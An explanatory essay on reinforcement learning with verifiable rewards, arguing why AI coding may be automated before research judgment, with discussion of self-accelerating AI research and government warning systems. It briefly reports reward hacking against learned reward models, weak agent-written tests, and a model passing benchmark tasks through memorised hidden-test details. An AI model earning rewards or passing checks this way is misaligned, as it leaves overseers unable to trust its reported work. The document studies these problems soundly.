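# Verifiable rewards and why AI coding skill may outpace research judgment

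## What is the argument that coding will be automated before research judgment?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. To build the next model, their researchers propose changes to the way a model learns, write code to test them, run the tests on expensive chips and keep what works. The policy writer Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that the leading laboratories have begun to hand large parts of this work to the models, and that all of them openly plan for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to build their successors.

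If AI does part of the work of improving AI, progress may speed up, an effect called self-acceleration. How soon this starts and how strong it gets depend partly on which parts of the work AI takes over first. Many forecasters expect AI to take over coding first, while people still decide what to try and what the results mean. A government that shared this expectation could monitor AI's coding skill and treat a high enough level as a warning.

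### One experiment from start to finish

Researchers usually cannot tell in advance which changes to a model will help, so they try them. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes an experiment as training a new model with some tweak to the process and checking whether the result improved. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, divides the work into experiment selection (thinking up ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring the experiments).

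A small project shows the difference between coding and research judgment. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and a learning-rate schedule changes that size during training. One common schedule raises the rate quickly at the start and then lowers it along a smooth curve. Suppose a researcher suspects that a steady rate with a sharp drop near the end would work better.

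| Step | What it involves in this project | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Decide that schedules deserve a month of staff time and chips, ahead of cleaner data or a new model design | Research judgment |
| Form a hypothesis | Guess that the usual schedule lowers the rate too soon, so the steady one should end with fewer prediction errors | Research judgment |
| Design the experiment | Pick three small model sizes, give both schedules the same data and compute, repeat each run from several random starting points, and tune the peak rate separately for each schedule | Research judgment |
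| Write the code | Add the schedule to the training program, set up the runs, record the measurements | Coding |
| Run it | Launch the runs, watch for crashes, restart what fails | Coding |
| Read the result | Find a small gain at two sizes and none at the largest, then work out whether the gain is chance or fades as models grow | Research judgment |
| Decide what next | Pay for a larger run, change the shape of the drop, or give the idea up | Research judgment |

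Coding takes up only two of the seven rows, but the rows don't represent equal hours of work. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, notes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that people at AI companies currently spend more labor on coding than on thinking up and selecting experiments.

Research judgment covers everything in the table except coding. Research taste is the narrower skill of picking directions and experiments that are likely to pay off. A researcher with good taste might have dropped the schedule idea at the start, or seen that the largest of the three models was the only one worth watching. Some authors use "research taste" more broadly. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, also includes interpreting experiments and setting the overall direction of research. He uses "coding" for anything to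 do with implementing experiments and the infrastructure they run on.

Coding and research judgment overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the research process as fractal, with small loops inside a big one. Within the single step of writing the code, an engineer thinks of a feature, drafts it, runs it and checks whether it works, many times. Each of those loops needs a little judgment. Whoever implements the new learning-rate schedule, for instance, has to decide whether a restarted run resumes at the rate where it left off, and a careless choice could spoil the comparison without causing a visible error. People also disagree about how much of AI research is coding. Hyperdimensional describes the work as largely optimizing complex software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, and regards much of it as reducible to software engineering. On that view, automating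 coding would automate much of the research.

### The argument in five steps

The argument runs as follows. The italics after each step give the question that tests it.

1. Training works best on tasks whose outcomes are cheap to check. *How does reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes teach a model to code?*
2. Code is cheap to check. *How much of software work can a test check?*
3. Research judgment is not cheap to check. *Can research judgment be trained when there is no test to pass?*
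4. So AI companies will automate coding before research judgment. *How far behind coding is AI research judgment in late 2026? How long after automated coding would automated research judgment arrive?*
5. So a warning tied to coding skill will come before self-acceleration. *Can AI speed up AI research while humans still supply the judgment? How early would a government warning based on coding skill fire?*

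The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a well-known version of the opening premise in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, he observes, are far easier to check than to do, such as solving a sudoku. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is; checking one takes seconds; many can be checked at once; the check tracks real quality closely; and solutions can be ranked by quality, not just marked right or wrong. When all five hold, he argues, a model learns faster because it can make a great many adjustments, each carrying a lot of information about what worked.

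The training method behind the premise is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called the verifier, rather than a person or learned model, decides whether an attempt earns a reward. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, named verifiability as the feature that best predicts which tasks neural networks will master. He said the model must be able to practice the task, which means starting afresh after each attempt, making many attempts and getting a reward automatically.

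Code seems to suit this very well, though Wei notes that reading someone else's code to see whether it is correct is tedious, and that checking is quick only after someone has written test cases that cover the program's behavior well. In the learning-rate project, an engineer could write a test that checks whether the rate at the thousandth step has the intended value. A computer can run that test in a fraction of a second and check thousands of versions of the code in parallel. Kokotajlo and Lifland give another reason to expect implementation to be automated first: coding data is plentiful, and companies can generate more of it artificially because code is easier to evaluate than the choice of an experiment.

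The question in the top row of the table, whether the schedule was worth a month, is hard to test. An answer would require knowing what the team would have found if it had spent the month on cleaner data, and nobody runs that month twice. Able researchers would disagree. A good idea can fail because of a bug or an unlucky run, and a poor one can look good at small scale. The runs do produce measurable error rates, but each measurement requires a training run and covers only the experiment that somebody chose to do. Wei illustrates the general point with a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate across a population. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast asking whether code passes its tests with asking whether a piece of research contributes substantially to its field.

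Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion that coding will be automated first also assumes that models acquire judgment mainly through the kind of training that needs results that are easy to check. They might acquire it another way, for example as a by-product of learning to plan and debug long programming projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this and accept that the first AI to master coding may already be a complete researcher, if coding is the last skill it acquires.

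Treating the full automation of coding as a warning also assumes that AI won't speed up research much until it has good judgment. If very fast, cheap coding is enough for a large speedup while people still supply the ideas, the warning could come too late, even if coding is automated before judgment.

### The milestones

Forecasters have named points along this path, and the names are easy to confuse. The definitions below all come from people working on AI 2027 or its successors, and they refer to work inside a leading AI company.

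The automated coder is the least demanding milestone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's forecasting model uses a more exact definition. A present-day company with the AI and no human coders must be able to work as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its computing power to run the system. Lifland told AXRP that human coders could still add something at this point, but the company could replace them all.

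The superhuman coder is a much higher bar. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, set these conditions:

- On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- Each agent on average completes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The multiple refers to the time a task takes, so the agent need not "think" or type 30 times as fast.
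- The agents can do this for coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise.

A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents, each finishing in a day what its best engineer finishes in thirty. The companion *Takeoff Forecast* defines this slightly differently, comparing the number of agents with the number of "human researchers" and their speed with that of the "top coder", so a company with more researchers than engineers would need more agents. An automated coder would only need to match what the company's 200 engineers could do without AI.

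The definition of a superhuman coder requires only "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company, but they do not require it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main case, elite human scientists direct large teams of agents that rapidly carry out their research vision. A superhuman coder would write the learning-rate code and start the runs almost at once, but a person would still have chosen to test the schedule.

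A superhuman AI researcher would have research judgment as well as coding skill. The 2025 *Takeoff Forecast* defines it as an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents, and can also match top researchers in other specialties. The AI Futures Project's later definition drops both multiples. Using 1% of a present-day company's computing power, the AI must match the research taste the company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best of them. It must also qualify as an automated coder, for which the allowance is 5%. An AI that met this standard could do all of the company's research and development on AI software, and its human researchers would be obsolete.

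### Why a government might want a warning tied to coding

Outsiders may have trouble seeing self-acceleration begin. Ball expects AI research to be automated almost entirely out of public view, without any single recognizable event. He compares the public to a bystander who sees one sports car pass at 200 miles an hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300, and who might not notice the enormous difference. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect or to rule out ahead of time. It adds that what outsiders know about automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

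Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the report on Noahpinion, the team warns that this automation could rapidly speed up AI progress with little notice and catch the government unprepared.

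A coding-based warning is a government alert or escalation triggered when AI coding skill crosses a stated level. Its main attraction is that people already measure coding skill. METR, which evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons, which measure how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Lifland told AXRP that his group found this trend the most useful for forecasting. They could extend it to the point where coding is automated, then reason about what would follow. Nobody has an equally established measure of research taste, so a government looking for a trigger would naturally choose coding.

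Existing proposals describe systems that could handle such an alert. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a clearinghouse through which AI developers, US agencies and other companies would share early information about capabilities that could be used for attack or defense. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, presents a version of this idea that divides participants into finders, who first identify a capability; coordinators, who sort and pass on reports; and defenders, who can act. For a coding alert, the finder might be a company or government evaluator whose tests show that a new model has crossed the level. A coordinating office would confirm the finding and send it to the agencies with power to respond.

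The value of the alert depends on whether officials have enough time to act between a confirmed warning and the development it was meant to precede. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. An agency cannot hire and train the staff for this work in the week after a warning.

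In the favorable case, the warning comes while people still set the pace of research, and agencies can check it, choose a response and carry it out before AI begins to speed up its own development.

The alert can also come far too early. If it goes out when AI crosses the coding level, officials may see nothing that looks like self-acceleration for years, and they may have learned to ignore the alarm by the time self-acceleration begins. Ball describes how people could dismiss the warning even when the acceleration is real, because the public fails to notice the change in speed and pundits call research automation another empty promise.

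The alarm could also come after acceleration has begun. AI below the chosen level may already have sped up the work, or the company may have used a model internally for months before anyone outside tested it. Officials would then have less time for each decision than they had planned.

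## How does reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes teach a model to code?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the probability of each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the model will usually write two different fixes if it is given the same bug twice. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by collecting several attempts at a task, scoring each one, and adjusting the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

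### One training step

Suppose the task comes from a software library that researchers use to train models. When someone restarts a crashed training run, the library starts the learning-rate schedule from step zero instead of resuming where it stopped. The model receives a description of this bug and a copy of all the project's files.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical setup in which the repository sits in a container, a sealed-off computing environment that also holds a test suite and ordinary developer tools. The model can run commands, edit files and run tests, and typically takes 15 to 50 of these actions to resolve one issue. The training program launches 8 to 16 attempts at the same issue, each from an identical copy of the container.

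At the end of each attempt, the verifier runs a set of tests that the model has not seen. One test might stop a run at step 500, restart it and check that the rate at step 501 matches that of an uninterrupted run. Others check that the change has not broken the rest of the library. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails, regardless of how the model made the repair.

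The training program then adjusts the model's weights. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would make the text of a passing attempt more or less likely, and moves the weight in the direction that makes the text more likely. It does the reverse for failing attempts. One step changes the model very little, so a training run needs many steps and many attempts. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes steps of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each task, or about 25,000 attempts per step. The attempts average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

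The reward is one number for the whole attempt, so the update treats good and bad steps alike. If the model finds the faulty file at once but fails because it botches the edit, the update discourages both steps. The update also encourages ten minutes of pointless searching if the attempt eventually passes. The method works because these errors tend to cancel across many attempts. If opening the right file early is more common in passing attempts than in failing ones, its probability rises on balance.

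### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The usual method for converting rewards into changes in the weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or one of its descendants. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced it. The "policy" is the model, and the "group" is the set of attempts at one task. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group and gives it an advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the push:

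$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of attempts, *rᵢ* is the reward for attempt *i*, and std is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the restart bug and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero, so the total for the two passes is equal in size and opposite in sign to the total for the six failures.

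The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A lone success on a hard task moves the model strongly towards what it did in that attempt, and a lone failure on a task it nearly always gets right moves it strongly away from what it did.

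An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict an attempt's reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need to train that network.

The advantages enter an objective, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, gives it in this form:

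$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref}\big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The ratio *ρ* is the model's current probability of writing attempt *o* on task *q*, divided by its probability when it wrote that attempt. The ratio starts at 1. The objective increases when *ρ* rises for an attempt with a positive advantage or falls for an attempt with a negative advantage.

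The clip stops the model from changing too much in response to one batch. With *ε* at 0.2, for example, a passing attempt stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a failing one once it has become 20% less likely. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Some later recipes, including those in *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the penalty so the model can explore more freely.

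### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each attempt's advantage is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, and *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage is zero instead of undefined. The model learns nothing about the task from these attempts because their identical rewards give no information about which approach was better. The same happens when all eight attempts pass.

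The chance of getting a usable group falls quickly as tasks get harder. A model that fixes a bug in one attempt out of ten will have at least one success in 81% of groups of sixteen. If it fixes the bug once in a thousand attempts, the figure is below 2%, so almost all the computing spent on that bug is wasted. Training programs therefore often discard groups with no successes. The objective in *Reasoning Curriculum* requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect attempt, and Xiaomi filters out all-pass and all-fail groups.

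Discarding a group saves computing but doesn't teach the model to fix the bug. The first successes have to come mainly from earlier stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes part of its success to the large amount of mathematics and code in the base model's training text, which let the model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose among. Xiaomi adds a stage before reinforcement learning that includes realistic records of agents working on coding and other tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends starting with issues that maintainers have labeled as suitable for newcomers and moving on to changes that span many files. *FC-SWE* (2026) has the model retry after a failed attempt, starting from the original repository with its failed repair and the verifier's output in view.

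These measures don't always work. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole repositories. Training collapsed at first. Several fixes made it stable, but the model still didn't learn. Verma then turned to distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one.

### What makes code good training material

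Wei's properties of a verifiable task and Karpathy's requirements for practice, described earlier, each affect how much the model learns during training from a given amount of computing.

A computer can check the result without human help. When GRPO appeared, the main alternative was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe such feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent between annotators. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking (earning the reward without doing what it was meant to measure) in large training runs. Where no test exists, a model can grade the answer against a rubric, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026),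 but this grader can be wrong, as a learned reward model can.

Checking also takes little compute compared with the rest of the work. In training Xiaomi's larger model, grading took 12.7% of the compute, even though Xiaomi had added slower grading by AI agents to the tests. Generating attempts took 43.8%, and updating the weights took 43.5%. However, it took some engineering to keep slow checks from holding up training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that evaluations took too long for it to apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, so R1 had improved little over its predecessor on such tasks. It suggested running evaluations in parallel with training. Xiaomi's system now works similarly, and when a batch is full it pauses unfinished attempts and resumes them in the next round.

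Engineers can produce coding tasks in bulk because working software already comes with tests. If they change a repository whose tests all pass so that a few fail, they create a bug, and those same tests can check the repair. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) describes SWE-smith, a method that collects such changes from models, fixed procedures and a project's history. *SWE-MILE* (2026) puts SWE-smith's output in the tens of thousands of tasks. Another variant, Self-Play SWE-RL, alternates between inserting bugs and repairing them during training, so the supply of tasks can grow along with the model's skill.

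The verdict must also be right most of the time. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a verifier as a channel that flips some of the true verdicts. If it accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones, right attempts receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the gap is zero and the model can't learn from the reward.

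Noise on this scale occurs in practice. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of mathematics training data in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct, often because the checker did not recognize a different way of writing the same number. They also cite AI judges that accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers when those answers opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A software test avoids both problems by running the code. Two repairs that look different but behave the same get the same verdict, and a confident opening sentence doesn't affect the result, though some tests do accept bad code.

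Finally, a computer can restore a repository exactly, so every attempt in a group can start from the same state. GRPO's comparison is fair only under that condition, which many kinds of work can't meet. A salesperson, for example, can't pitch to the same customer sixteen times from the same starting point. With software, the training program can also return to the middle of an attempt. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) tries a different action from a saved state and runs the test suite to see which choice worked out better. This eases the problem of one reward covering a whole attempt. Given the same amount of time, the method scored 5.0 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests.

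### From DeepSeekMath to the methods of 2026

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to school and competition mathematics in February 2024, sampling 64 attempts per question. A learned model supplied the rewards, and researchers paired GRPO with answer-checking programs only later. *Tulu 3*, an openly published training recipe, gave RLVR its name that November and used it as a final polishing stage. That stage used only about 10,000 prompts, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which calls it a precursor of later reasoning models.

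DeepSeek then showed how well the method could work without human examples of reasoning. It took a base model, one trained only to predict text, and ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, competition programming and logic. A rule checked the mathematical answers, and a compiler and test cases checked the code. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, for 10,400 steps. Training raised the score of the model, named R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to recheck its work, although the training did not explicitly reward either.

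By late 2026 researchers had modified GRPO in many ways without abandoning it. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced which new methods had reached seven open-source training frameworks, the software packages that people use to run this kind of training. Out of 1,598 papers that proposed a general method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had reached even one framework. The methods that spread furthest mostly repair specific faults:

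- Clip-higher raises the upper limit of the clip, so that unlikely but useful tokens can gain probability faster. It counters a tendency for the model's attempts to become too alike. All seven frameworks include it.
- Dynamic sampling discards groups in which every attempt got the same reward.
- Dr. GRPO removes a bias in the original formula that inflates the length of answers.
- GSPO calculates the ratio *ρ* over a whole attempt, where the original GRPO did so token by token. This steadies the training of models that use only part of their weights for each token. It reached five of the frameworks within a week of publication.

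The training setup has changed more than the algorithm itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses GRPO to train separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trains a single model to imitate them all. Xiaomi mixes coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks in one run, with 49 times as many attempts per step as R1-Zero. It also goes beyond the binary reward by comparing solutions within a group, so two repairs that both pass the tests can earn different credit if one is better. During this training, which cost $2.6 million, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

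These details come from companies that release their models openly. According to Lambert's book, the developers of the most complex models have not published their full training processes, so outsiders can't tell how closely the leading American laboratories follow the same methods.

### Does the training add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

If a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn, reinforcement learning may only make it do more often what it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises sharply while pass@256 barely changes. A model that had gained a new ability should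 stay ahead of the base model even at large *k*.

*DeepSeekMath* reported early on that reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer right more often but did not improve pass@k. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A study by Yue and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, brought prominence to the question of whether such training expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that standard RLVR often improved pass@1 but failed to expand that range at large *k*, and sometimes narrowed it.

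*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. When the base model attempted each problem 64 times, it solved 23.5% of them on an average attempt and solved every problem at least once. So on these problems, reinforcement learning added no solutions that the base model couldn't reach with repeated attempts. The problems were easy, though, and the same paper found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

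Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

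This could support the reliability account, since the base model wrote 96% of the text and evidently had most of the necessary skill. But the substituted tokens redirected everything after them, and the answers nearly doubled in length. Zhang and colleagues also sharpened the base model's own probabilities, making its likely tokens even more likely. This brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. At some points, reinforcement learning had led the model to choose different tokens from those the base model would have chosen.

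Training also made the model's attempts less varied. Over 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Over 16 attempts, however, the trained model solved 40.0% and the base model 30.0%, so its advantage extended beyond a single attempt.

Researchers who think RLVR can add abilities attribute the earlier negative results to the choice of tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model fails every attempt at problems just beyond its reach, so those problems supply no training signal. It proposes ordering the training so that the model works up to them gradually. After mastering easier problems, the model may start to solve some that it would almost never have solved originally, and ordinary GRPO can then train on them. This is plausible and fits the finding that longer training adds some reasoning ability.

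The evidence for the reliability account is stronger for short training runs on small models than for longer runs or larger models. Most of the detailed studies use models with a few billion weights and mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k on such problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, whereas a random edit has almost no chance of repairing a repository. The large gains that DeepSeek and Xiaomi report are compatible with either account, because both companies measured average success over single attempts, which would rise in both cases.

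Greater reliability could matter a great deal for coding even if it were the training's only benefit. Suppose a programming task has twenty steps and the model can't recover from an error in any of them. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. A model could go from failing most long tasks to finishing most of them without learning any new skills. If training only improves reliability, it would help less with a skill that the base model almost never shows, because there would be few successes to build on.

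## How much of software work can a test check?

In RLVR, a model can learn only what the verifier's verdicts distinguish. The tests for the restart bug confirm that the learning rate is right after a restart and that the rest of the library still works. A repair could pass all of them and still have faults that would lead the library's owners to refuse it:

- It might duplicate forty lines that already exist elsewhere, so the next person to change the schedule has to find and edit both copies.
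- It might leave the manual describing the old behavior.
- It might load the saved run in a way that lets a tampered file execute commands on the user's machine.
- It might solve the wrong problem. Some researchers restart the schedule on purpose, and the person who reported the bug may have wanted a setting that allows either behavior.

Other programs can catch some of this. A linter flags bad formatting, and a scanner looks for known security flaws. Even so, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites studies in which AI-generated code frequently introduced vulnerabilities, though the evidence is mixed. It is much harder to write a test for whether developers chose the right thing to build, or organized the code so that people can keep changing it.

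### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

On most shared software projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main version. In August 2025, METR used this standard to find out how much automatic scoring misses. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Each task had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent worked without seeing the tests those developers had written. METR scored the agent's changes with those tests, and its staff separately judged whether the changes were ready to merge.

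The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed every test. None of those four included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly implement the core of the task. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. The agent had therefore done useful work, but the 38% pass rate overstated how much of it was finished.

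Four passing patches is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR (2026) followed up with real maintainers and newer models. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

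Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The average merge score was 24 points below the average test score. Some rejections concerned only style or project conventions, but in others the patch failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. METR does not regard this as proof that the models lack some ability, because they had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Merge rates also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

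Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, so a training program that used their verdicts as rewards would also have a noisy verifier.

Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to merge code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric that covers correct behavior, style and project conventions. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tier. That low score reflects both difficult tasks and high standards, so it doesn't by itself measure the gap between code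 that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge.

A merge also does not prove that a change works. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents offered as performance improvements. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, and nearly half of the 30 altered the program's behavior on inputs their tests did not cover.

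The tests that agents write often check very little. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit checks of the result. The classification is based on the form of the code, so it may miss some checks. But a test without a check will usually pass as long as the program doesn't crash. If a company turned these pull requests into training tasks, their tests would make poor verifiers.

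### When the tests are wrong

A test can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

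In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three although the task description covers only one.

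OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, if all 82 problems, which make up 16% of the benchmark, were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models had inside knowledge because their training text included the projects' later history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered which software version had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

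METR's maintainers had reviewed 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because a patch can fail a badly designed test and also be wrong. OpenAI checked whether the tests would reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether models had submitted correct solutions that the tests rejected.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July it had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which AI agents inspected suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the same suspicious tasks, and the engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that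 an incomplete solution could pass.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks have broken tests or instructions, the top model must have passed some of them, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have guessed unstated requirements, memorized answers or benefited from weak tests.

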